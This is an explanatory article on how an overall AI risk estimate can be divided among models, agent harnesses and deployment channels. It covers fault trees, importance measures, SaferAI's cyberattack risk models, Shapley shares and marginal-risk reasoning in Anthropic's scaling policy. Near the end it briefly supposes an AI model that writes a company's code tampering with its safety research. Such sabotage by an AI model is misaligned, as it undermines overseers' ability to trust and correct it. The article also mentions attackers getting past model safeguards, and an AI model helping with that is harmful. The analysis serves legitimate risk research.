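# Dividing an overall AI risk estimate among models, components and deployment channels

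## What it means to divide a risk estimate

An aggregate AI risk estimate gives the probability of a stated outcome, or the expected harm from it, over a stated period and across all AI sources. Dividing the estimate, which is called attribution, means assigning parts of it to particular sources, such as one company's model, a weak safeguard, the software that lets a model act on a computer, or the channel through which a user reached the model. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and some doubt that it makes sense for the largest risks.

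Risk is usually defined as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines it this way in nearly the same words as the international product-safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recounts that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 to also include the scenario, treating risk as a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario matters for dividing a risk estimate because a number such as 5% has no parts to assign by itself.

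A usable estimate specifies the outcome, the period, the population whose harm counts, and whether the number is a probability or an expected harm. For example, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the study's abstract, the median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

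The gap of 1.2 percentage points already reflects a coarse division between the risk the experts expected anyway and the risk they attributed to capable LLMs as a class. It does not separate one developer from another, or a model that anyone can download from one behind a monitored service. The estimate also changes with evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their 2028 figure after they saw the results of a randomized trial of LLM help with laboratory work. They also expected a fivefold gain in skill in a future trial to correspond to only a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak. A gain in skill measured in a laboratory is a different quantity from a gain in annual risk, so anyone making an attribution has to specify which of the two they are dividing.

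The choice of event can greatly change a risk estimate. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that the same system looks safe if the event is "this interaction causes harm" and dangerous if it is "some interaction causes harm this year". Suppose that people hold a billion independent conversations a year with a system, and that one in a billion does serious harm. The risk per conversation is negligible, but the chance of at least one serious harm in the year is about 63%. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever definition of the event puts its system in a lower risk class. A provider that wants a small share of a total risk has the same incentive.

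Expected harm is the other common form of the total. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposed system for monitoring AI risk during operation, write it as

$$R = \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ runs over the possible outcomes, $p(\omega)$ is the probability of each and $L(\omega)$ the size of its harm. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths and a certainty of 1,000 deaths come out equal. Many people would not treat the two alike, and Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk: an extreme harm can pass as minor if it is unlikely enough. The two forms can also divide differently. A chatbot that does a little damage to millions of people may dominate a total of expected harm and hardly register in the probability of a catastrophe.

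Often there is no number to divide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk standards accept qualitative and semi-quantitative statements as well as quantitative ones. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds and use tiers such as "High" and "Critical". These tiers cannot be split into fractions and assigned to individual pieces of software.

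Where a total risk estimate exists, dividing it can help with practical decisions. A government with money for protection may have to choose between better filters on chatbots and tighter control of the reagents an attacker would need, and the total doesn't help it choose. A company about to release a model needs to know what the release would change. These two uses call for different calculations, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. A calculation to check whether a model has crossed a threshold has to be clear only at that boundary, while one to find which safeguard helps most has to get the causal pathways right. Jackson and colleagues warn that using one calculation for both may distort the answers.

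The remaining reason to divide a risk estimate is to assign responsibility. Cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers and hosting platforms all have some opportunity to reduce the risk, and Bengio and colleagues list determining who is best placed to do so among the main difficulties for policymakers. Regulators setting duties and insurers setting premiums need some way to distinguish among these parties.

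### Three questions that look alike

The question "How much of the risk is due to this model?" can be about what caused a past event, how much the model adds to a future risk, or what share of the risk its developer should be held responsible for.

Statisticians distinguish questions about the effects of causes, which look forward, from questions about the causes of effects, which look back. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) traces this distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843 and argues that the two kinds of question need different tools. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives the example of Ann, who has a headache and wonders whether to take an aspirin. Her question is about the effects of a cause, and a trial on many people with headaches can answer it. If she takes the aspirin and her headache goes away, she may ask whether the aspirin did it, which is a question about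 the cause of an effect. No trial can settle that for her, because nobody can observe the same headache without the aspirin. Epidemiologists face the same problem in court, where they can testify about groups but the case is about one person.

The difficulty is worse for AI, where records of events are limited. Jackson and colleagues observe that it is hard to tell how much an AI system contributed to an incident and how much its users did. The common public lists of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role, even when other sources confirm it.

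*Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) calls the cause of an observed effect fundamental to allocating responsibility, but causation alone cannot settle who is responsible. Suppose two firms each have a product that would have been enough for a certain attack. If only one product were removed, the attack would still happen, so neither firm meets the test that the harm would not have occurred without its product. Few people would excuse both firms. Anyone who holds them responsible needs a further principle that measurement cannot supply, perhaps about fault or about who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

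Documents that guide real decisions mix questions about future risk with questions about what caused a past event. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, dealt with future risk by setting out when the company should add protections before training or releasing stronger models. Yet it defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without it, which is a test for a past event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that "directly" excludes contributing causes, such as an arms race that a new model helps start, and that the focus on a single model excludes harm from several models together.

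### Three products and eight worlds

An invented example with three products illustrates the differences. A is a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and sells access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. B is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. T is an agent harness, software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. The risk is the probability of some catastrophe within one year, which is 1% without any AI. The table gives the risk for every combination of the three products.

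| Products in the world | Points above the no-AI baseline | Total annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| A | 2 | 3% |
| B | 2 | 3% |
| T | 0 | 1% |
| A and B | 2.5 | 3.5% |
| A and T | 5 | 6% |
| B and T | 4 | 5% |
| A, B and T | 6 | 7% |

Take the world with A alone. How much future risk does A add? Two percentage points, and the table gives the answer at once.

Now suppose that a catastrophe happens in that world. Even if the table is known perfectly, it is consistent with any probability from two thirds to 100% that A caused the catastrophe. If A never prevents a catastrophe, then of every 300 catastrophes in ten thousand such years, 100 would have happened anyway and 200 would not, so the probability is two thirds. But A might also prevent some, for instance because defenders use it too. In the extreme case, A prevents every catastrophe that would have happened in the no-AI world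 and causes all 300 that do happen, so the probability is 100%.

The table doesn't show how much of the 3% A's developer should be held responsible for. One person may assign the developer the full 2 points, since they appear when A does. Another may assign part of them to the attackers, or to a government that left an obvious target undefended.

When more than one product exists, even the question of how much risk a product adds has no single answer. A and B each add 2 points on their own, but together they add 2.5 rather than 4, mainly because they are substitutes. Most people who would misuse one can make do with the other, so the second to arrive adds little risk. (A small part of the shortfall would remain even if A and B worked independently, because a year in which both led to a catastrophe would count only once, making the total 3.96.) The developer of A can truthfully say that its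 model adds half a point to a world that already has B, and B's developer can say the same about a world that already has A. If both claims go into the accounts, they total 1 point, although the two products together add 2.5.

The harness, T, works the other way. It adds no risk on its own because it does nothing without a model. Adding it to A raises the risk from 2 points to 5, and adding it to B raises the risk from 2 to 4. T and the models are complements, since each makes the other more dangerous. When both models already exist, T raises the total from 2.5 to 6, and this increase of 3.5 points is more than either model adds by itself. T can therefore count as harmless or as the most dangerous of the three, depending on what else exists when its contribution is measured.

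The single contributions, 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for T, add up to 4, but the three together add 6. The other 2 points are the net effect of the overlap between the models and the much larger boost that T gives them, so they don't belong to any single product. Banerjee and Raju face the same gap when they split a system's risk among its data, hardware and models. They use an "approximately equal" sign between the total and the sum of the parts, and say that they are not claiming that the parts are independent causes. Their calibration procedure distributes any interactions among the three parts. This is workable for monitoring, but a different calibration could give different parts for the same system.

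The gap also matters for rules that apply to one product at a time. If a regulator approves any product that adds less than 3 points by itself, A, B and T all pass, but together they add 6. Kasirzadeh raises this possibility for AI companies' safety frameworks, where several models that are each below the threshold for catastrophic risk might exceed it collectively.

### Five positions

There are several views on what to do with the 6 points. One is to trace the harm from a model's capability through an attacker's actions to the damage and estimate each step, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does with techniques from safety engineering. Many developers prefer to count only each model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a world that already has the others. A third view is to divide the whole total by a fixed rule whose parts must sum to it, such as the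 Shapley value, which averages the risk each product adds over every order in which the products could arrive. Another approach, which includes Banerjee and Raju's risk budgets, starts with the total risk that society or an organisation is willing to bear and sets a limit for each source in advance. Some critics refuse to divide the total where the danger lies in the interactions, because any share would misdescribe how the harm comes about.

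These positions differ on three points. The first is whether T counts as a component with its own risk, or whether that risk belongs to whichever model runs inside it. The second is how much the deployment channel matters, and so whether B's risk lies in its weights or in the fact that nobody can monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. The third is whether the data can support an attribution at all, since the table has eight rows and only one of them can be observed at a time in the real world.

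## Tracing harm step by step with risk models

Nobody can observe more than one row of the table of eight worlds, so the figures in the other rows have to be estimated. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have the same difficulty, since they cannot measure how often meltdowns occur by waiting for enough of them. They break the accident into smaller events that are common enough to count or simple enough to judge, and calculate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of those events. This calculation is called a risk model, and "model" here has a different meaning than in "AI model".

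The case for doing the same with AI is strong. Once the steps are written down, an analyst can fill in the missing rows by changing one number, such as how often a safeguard fails, and seeing how the total changes. Critics can also dispute a particular number or point to a missing step, which is hard to do with a bare estimate of 5%. The steps also connect laboratory tests to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, because a score leaves out how attackers behave, whom they target and how the damage occurs.

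### Fault trees and the 1975 reactor study

Risk analysts mostly use two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the unwanted event, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures of which any one is enough. For independent events with probabilities $p$ and $q$, an AND gate gives $pq$ and an OR gate gives $p+q-pq$. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that particular accident.

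Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both diagrams to the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Regulators had earlier argued that a reactor's physical barriers would stop any release of radioactivity, but in 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach them. Regulators then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely, which required probabilities. WASH-1400 provided some and unexpectedly found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures on which regulators had concentrated.

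The study drew fierce criticism, and the NRC partly rejected its findings in 1979. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and operators misread the state of the plant, much the kind of sequence the study had highlighted. This is encouraging for dividing a risk, because the study's finding about the main causes held up even though its numbers were in doubt. An error that inflates every path by the same factor changes the total but not the shares, which are distorted only when an error affects some paths more than others.

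### Three measures of importance

An importance measure is a number for how much the total would change if one event became certain or impossible. Reliability engineers commonly use three of them. Let $R$ be the total probability, $R_i^{1}$ the total if event $i$ were certain, and $R_i^{0}$ the total if it were impossible. Then

$$\text{Birnbaum}_i = R_i^{1}-R_i^{0},\qquad \text{Fussell-Vesely}_i=\frac{R-R_i^{0}}{R},\qquad \text{Risk achievement worth}_i=\frac{R_i^{1}}{R}.$$

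The Birnbaum measure is the rate at which total risk changes with the event's probability. Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of total risk that would disappear if the event could not happen. Textbooks often define it using the combinations of failures that contain the event, which gives nearly the same number when probabilities are small. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk would grow if the event were certain.

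Suppose a catastrophe can happen by two routes in a given year. On the first, somebody makes a serious attempt through a company's API (probability 0.10) and the company's safeguard fails (probability 0.05). The second runs through an open-weight model and leads to a catastrophe with probability 0.002. If these events are independent, the API route has a probability of 0.005 and the total is $0.005+0.002-0.00001$, or about 0.007.

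| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt through the API | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 7.4 |
| Safeguard failure | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 14.6 |
| Catastrophe by the open-weight route | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.28 | 143 |

A perfect safeguard would remove about 71% of the risk. Switching off the existing safeguard would multiply the risk by 14.6, to about 10%. The company can also use the Birnbaum figure to calculate the effect of a partial improvement. Halving the safeguard's failure rate would lower the risk by 0.025 times that figure, or about 0.0025, which is more than a third of the total risk.

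The three Fussell-Vesely values sum to about 1.71 before rounding, so they can't be read as shares of the total risk. The API route needs both an attempt and a safeguard failure, so removing either event removes the entire route, and each event's value includes the route's whole contribution. The sum also depends on how finely the analyst divides the tree. If the analyst splits the open-weight route into an attempt with probability 0.04 and a success with probability 0.05, the total risk stays the same, but the Fussell-Vesely values now sum to about 2. The risk achievement worth of 143 also depends partly on how the tree is drawn. It is so high because the event in that row is already a completed catastrophe. After the split, no event in the open-weight route has a value above 8.

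These measures are therefore useful for estimating what would change if we fixed one part, but they cannot be used to divide the risk among the parts. A cyberattack, for example, is roughly a chain of steps that must all succeed. If such a chain has ten steps, each step has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to model AI misuse in this way. Its lead author works at SaferAI, the research organisation that also produced the study's general methodology. The study uses nine scenarios, each pairing a type of attacker with a target and a method. At the low end, a lone amateur sends phishing emails and redirects a company's invoices. Small groups steal data or sell stolen passwords, and more professional gangs knock services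 offline or hold a firm's files to ransom. At the high end, state-backed teams sabotage the electricity supply and steal weapons designs. Ransomware and sabotage each have two scenarios, one with a small target and one with a large target, to test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims.

Each risk model estimates the expected loss per year as a product:

$$\text{annual loss}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}.$$

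For ransomware attacks on small firms by attackers without AI help, the best guesses are 10 gangs, 200 attacks a year by each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year. The damage consists of an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, and $650,000 in recovery costs. The team checked the result by scaling the gangs' ransom income up to the whole ransomware trade, which gave about $600 million a year, fairly close to an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024.

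The probability of success is itself a chain. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how hackers operate, lists 14 objectives called tactics, such as gaining initial access to a network or escalating privileges, which means obtaining an administrator's powers. The team kept a tactic in the chain only if failing at it would end the attack, and then multiplied:

$$P(\text{success})=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{i-1},B),$$

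where $s_i$ is success at tactic $i$ and $B$ is the attacker's AI capability. Two benchmarks stand in for that capability. Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles, which the team ordered by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each number in the chain depends on one of the two, and the fit is sometimes loose. The success of ransom demands, for instance, depends on Cybench because its cryptography puzzles have at least something to do with encrypting a victim's files.

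No data connect a benchmark score to a gang's success rate, so Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the connection. They approached 43, of whom nine took part. For each number in the chain, the experts estimated what it would become if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. With ten numbers and five difficulty levels, each expert had 50 estimates to make for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different imaginary experts.

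A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. In each run, it picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. Many runs produced a spread of possible losses. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high numbers together. Mixing them with an optimist's low ones would make the spread look too narrow.

The team compared the no-AI baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent scored 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that solves even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. At the late-2025 level, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise for phishing, and fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The LLM's explanation for the falls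 was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the team also noticed that the LLM's ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the average by giving less weight to rare, large losses.

The estimates are very uncertain. The simulated experts gave 0.66 as the most likely value for the chance that a ransomware gang using late-2025 AI gets into a small firm's network, with a 90% range of 0.18 to 0.93. Murray and colleagues advise against using the absolute figures for decisions and think the comparisons are more useful.

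### Bottlenecks and gains

Since Fussell-Vesely importance cannot tell the steps of a chain apart, SaferAI uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. To find where attackers most often fail, it calculates each tactic's normalised surprisal,

$$\frac{-\log p_t}{-\sum_j \log p_j},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of succeeding at tactic $t$ after succeeding at the ones before it. A step that always succeeds scores zero, and the scores of all the steps sum to one. In the baseline for small-firm ransomware, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to the rest of the network) has a 65% chance of success. With a 6.4% chance for the whole chain, that makes lateral movement responsible for about 16% of the total difficulty. The final step, in which the gang encrypts the files, has an 80% chance and accounts for about 8%.

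AI changes the order of the obstacles attackers face. In the scenario that the human experts estimated, privilege escalation is a bigger obstacle than lateral movement for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with late-2025 AI. Initial access is the second-largest obstacle in both cases, but it matters relatively less for attackers whose AI solves every benchmark task. A defender who relied on the no-AI ranking could strengthen a step that AI has already made easy.

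A step's difficulty is different from its share of the increase in risk due to AI. To calculate that share, Murray and colleagues apply the Shapley value to factors rather than to products. Because their risk models multiply the factors and they apply the method to the logarithm of the risk, averaging over every order makes a factor's contribution the logarithm of the ratio between its value with AI and its value without. They then scale the contributions so that their absolute sizes sum to 100%, with a minus sign for any factor that fell.

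For small-firm ransomware, privilege escalation accounts for most of the late-2025 rise in the chance of success, and lateral movement accounts for little. At the saturated level, the contributions are more even, and lateral movement contributes meaningfully. Across all nine scenarios, the notable contributors are execution (getting malicious code to run), initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the final damaging step. Their contributions vary between scenarios, and that of initial access is negative in some. None of the four main factors is the largest contributor in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest.

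These shares depend on the choice of a logarithmic scale. Suppose that AI doubles the number of gangs and raises their success rate by half. The $102 million becomes $306 million, an increase of $204 million. Doubling the gangs alone would have added $102 million, and the higher success rate alone would have added $51 million. The remaining $51 million appears only when both happen. With logarithms, the gangs get 63% of the whole increase and the success rate gets 37%, so the remaining $51 million is divided between them and not shown separately.

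The LLM's errors can also distort the shares. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. If AI tripled the number of gangs and raised their success rate by half, the gangs' share of the increase would be 73%. If the estimate of the new number of gangs were 40% too low, the calculated share would be 59%. In the eight scenarios that only the LLM estimated, the shares may therefore give too much weight to better attacks and too little to more attackers or larger losses.

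### Should experts estimate the total directly?

A much quicker method is to describe an AI system to the same cybersecurity experts, including everything known about what it can do, and ask how much damage they expect from it in a year. Sceptics of the stepwise method think this would give a better total. An expert who has studied a system knows far more about it than two benchmark scores convey, and can also allow for reactions that a fixed chain leaves out. Gangs attack more often when attacks pay well, defenders spend more as their losses mount, and the easiest victims run out. Governments may step in if damage becomes extreme, and software makers may use the same AI to find their own flaws first. Omitting just one such reaction could add more error to the total than careful work on a single step would remove. The sceptics also doubt the comparison with nuclear power, where they think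 the risk model itself contributes much more to the estimate. In their view, multiplying attackers by attempts by damage adds little to what an expert could estimate without it.

Defenders of the stepwise method reply that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on the answers more readily. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s also found that breaking a question into parts gave better estimates than asking only about the whole, although nobody knows whether this applies to AI. Defenders admit that the gain may disappear when they multiply the narrow answers together.

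Sceptics see easy agreement on the individual steps as a warning sign. If experts accept the same numbers for every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The modellers chose that structure, so the chain hides the disagreement that matters most. Defenders answer that people who give different totals may have different attacks in mind, even when they read the same question. Narrow questions help to separate misunderstandings from real differences of opinion. But averaging over many interpretations of a question may also be a strength, as it can be with crowds of forecasters, though the defenders concede that they have not tested this.

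Much of the dispute is about whether the factors in a risk model are independent. SaferAI's risk models make each step depend on success at the previous one and on the AI's benchmark scores, but otherwise treat the factors as unrelated. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, gangs make 100 successful attacks a year that cost $0.5 million each, and in the other, high profits draw them into 300 attacks that cost $1.5 million each. The expected loss is $250 million a year. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost gives only $200 million, because it ignores that attacks are more numerous when each one costs more. *The Role of Risk Modeling* observes that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. Statisticians can represent them with copulas, functions that link the distributions of several quantities, but experts would then also have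 to estimate the strength of each link, which may be harder than anything they estimate now.

The stepwise method has an advantage for attribution because a total cannot show where the risk comes from, and the method's critics don't really contest this. Experts could explain their totals in words, but those explanations would be hard to compare. The method's proponents hope eventually to collect both stepwise and direct estimates and use the direct ones to check the chain. That seems right, but if the chain gives $300 million and the experts expect $1 billion, something is missing from the chain. Scaling up every step until the numbers match would assume that the missing risk divides in the same proportions as the known risk. Risk from new kinds of attack or a change in how defenders behave probably would not divide that way.

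### When the steps are harder to list

Cybercrime is comparatively easy to assess because it happens every day and leaves at least some records. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) set out to cover harms with no history as well. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering tradition to which WASH-1400 belongs, in three ways. First, assessors look for hazards by going through a standard list of an AI system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its domain knowledge and the tools it can reach, so that they don't consider only the dangers people already talk about. Second, they trace paths from those aspects to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Third, they handle uncertainty by dividing scenarios into parts, comparing each part with reference examples and writing down the assumptions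 behind every judgement. A report card then combines all the estimates.

The estimates are bands, typically an order of magnitude wide. That width reflects the uncertainty in the evidence, but it limits how finely anyone can divide the total. If two sources both fall in the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, they could be equal, or one could be nearly ten times the other.

Wisakanto and colleagues also describe a limit on what a fault tree can analyse. An engineer can analyse a power grid by listing its generators, lines and breakers and combining their failure rates. A neural network has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, and its developers can change its behaviour with further training. The AI system may also fail in ways that nobody put on the diagram. The steps in their risk models therefore mostly describe what the system can do and what happens next, rather than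 processes within the network. A risk model of this kind can attribute risk to an AI system's biological knowledge or its internet access, but not to particular sets of weights.

The Bayesian network is a more flexible form of the same idea, and SaferAI's risk models use it too. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities connected by arrows. The probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities with arrows pointing to it, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for others. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with a proposal to use such networks to set risk thresholds. They note that larger networks become hard to compute and need more probabilities than experts can reliably supply.

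A diagram can only contain events that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose an ongoing process for identifying more of them. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would assign each a probability and a loss. They model this on the US terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, in a scenario that specified the street corner and the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Repeating the exercise would move events out of the last group. Events still in that group are missing from any estimate, so a company said to account for 20% of the risk accounts for 20% of only the risk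 that someone has already described.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) traces failures in AI agents that act in several steps through seven layers, including sensors, data, computation and timing. In one example, corrupted sensor readings delay a warehouse robot's decisions until it makes an unsafe movement. Karim and colleagues multiply five factors, including the frequency and severity of the threat, and divide by the effectiveness of the controls, which they define as the probability of a catastrophe with the baseline controls divided by the probability with the controls under study. For the robot, effectiveness was about 1.5, so the controls lowered the chance of a catastrophe by roughly a third. They warn that overlapping controls need to be assessed together, because otherwise the analyst counts the same protection twice.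 Their final score for the robot, about 2.6 million, has no unit and is meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same method.

### From attack steps to AI models

None of this work assigns a share of risk to a named AI model. When Murray and colleagues attribute part of an increase to privilege escalation, they mean that AI with a certain benchmark score helps attackers at that step. Two AI models with the same scores would get the same risk estimate, regardless of who made them or how people gained access to them.

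Attributing the risk at each step to particular AI models would require more information, including how well each model performs with the harness attackers would really use and how much access attackers have to its dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario has complete access, either because the attacker has got past a closed model's safeguards or because the weights are open. They left out the chance of refusal because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards, but they suggest adding it as another factor in the product. That factor could take a different value for each deployment channel, so the risk estimate could differ between a monitored API and a downloaded copy.

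The analyst would also need to know how many attackers use each AI model. The risk models allow the capability at the start of the chain to be a mixture of several AI models with different scores, but someone would have to supply the proportions, and criminals rarely disclose which models they use. Adding up the nine scenarios also wouldn't give total cyber risk, because the team picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help, and some of them overlap. For example, most of the harm from selling stolen passwords occurs when a buyer uses them, possibly in a ransomware attack that another scenario already covers.

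Even with all of these numbers, the analyst would still have to decide what the share means. Suppose that AI raises the yearly loss from small-firm ransomware from $102 million to $202 million and that every gang uses model A. An equally capable model B is available, and the gangs would switch to it at once if A disappeared. If the analyst follows the chain from the tool to the damage, A's share is the whole extra $100 million. If the analyst removes A and lets the gangs switch to B, the loss stays the same, so A's share is zero. Both answers come from the same risk model with the same probabilities, and A's developer has an obvious reason to prefer the second.

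## Counting only what each model adds

A good argument for counting only marginal risk, even when that leaves a developer with a share of zero, is that a company controls only its own model. Suppose that B and T from the example of three products are already on the market and A's developer is deciding whether to release A. The risk is 4 points above the no-AI baseline without A and 6 points above it with A, so releasing A adds 2 points of risk. A would have added 5 points if only T were on the market, but A's developer can't remove B.

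This reasoning shaped Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Under the previous version, Anthropic had committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version describes a collective action problem, in which no developer can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. If one developer paused to add protections while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

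Part of the argument against one company pausing is arithmetic. A pause removes only that company's marginal risk, which may be small. This is hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the baseline. The rest is a prediction that the pause would leave the world worse off, meaning that the company's marginal risk is negative. That prediction is easier to doubt because any company can make it about itself.

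Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its promises to delay depend on the competition. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their level of protection. It makes no such promise if a competitor has a comparable model but can't make that argument. This fits marginal reasoning, because a pause removes the most risk when nobody else has a comparable model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

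GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the change with reservations in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Added first and added last

The table compares adding each of the three products to a world that has none of them with adding it to a world that has the other two.

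| Product | Points when added first | Points when added last |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 3.5 |
| Sum | 4 | 6.5 |

The three products together add 6 points, but neither column sums to that total. Measuring each product as if it were added first counts the overlap between A and B twice and leaves out the boost that T gives them. Measuring each as if it were added last leaves out the overlap and counts the boost more than once, because removing T eliminates the boost and removing either model shrinks it.

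Last-in figures are too small for products that can replace each other and too large for products that depend on each other. In this example the two errors nearly cancel, by luck. If A and B were the only products, the last-in figures would sum to 1, against a total of 2.5. If A and T were the only products, A would add 5 and T would add 3, for a sum of 8 against a total of 5. A's score of 2 in both columns is also a coincidence, since A adds 0.5 when B is the only other product and 5 when T is.

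The figures also depend on who owns the models. When separate companies develop A and B, their last-in contributions are 2 and 1 points. If one company bought both, its contribution would be the full 6 points, because T does nothing without a model to run. The products would be as dangerous as before, but the buyer could no longer excuse each model by pointing to the other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the new policy, avoids that excuse by assessing the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally.

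### Ten models that can replace each other

Suppose that ten companies sell models that are equally useful to an attacker, who needs only one. The presence of at least one such model raises the annual risk by 5 points. For a set $S$ of available models, the added risk is

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S \text{ is empty,}\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If any one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses one of the other nine and the risk stays the same, so each model adds zero risk when added last. All ten companies can truthfully say that their model makes no difference, even though the risk would fall by 5 points if all ten withdrew.

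This matters even when the models aren't perfect substitutes. Suppose an attacker asks ten chatbots for help with a step he can't manage alone, and each chatbot's safeguards fail 30% of the time, independently of the others. His chance of getting help from at least one is $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. If one company made its safeguards perfect, his chance would fall only to about 96%. Adding up the reductions that each of the ten companies could achieve alone in this way gives only about 12 of the 97 percentage points. But if all ten cut their failure rate to 3%, his chance would fall to about 26%.

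Ten companies that each weighed costs against marginal risk would see little reason to pay for better safeguards. Defenders of marginal risk can answer that the situation is at fault and that the remedy is a rule that binds every company. Anthropic takes this position in its policy, which recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. This answer seems right about a single company's decision, but defenders who give it concede that a marginal risk of zero is no evidence that a company contributes nothing to the total risk.

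Substitution is also more plausible for some threats than for others. A terrorist looking for help with a known weapon can try another company's chatbot. But if a model that writes much of Anthropic's code tampered with the company's safety research, a rival's model would not have done the same damage in its place unless Anthropic had given it the same work. For harms inside a company, the marginal risk may therefore be close to the total risk.

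### Risk if every developer did the same

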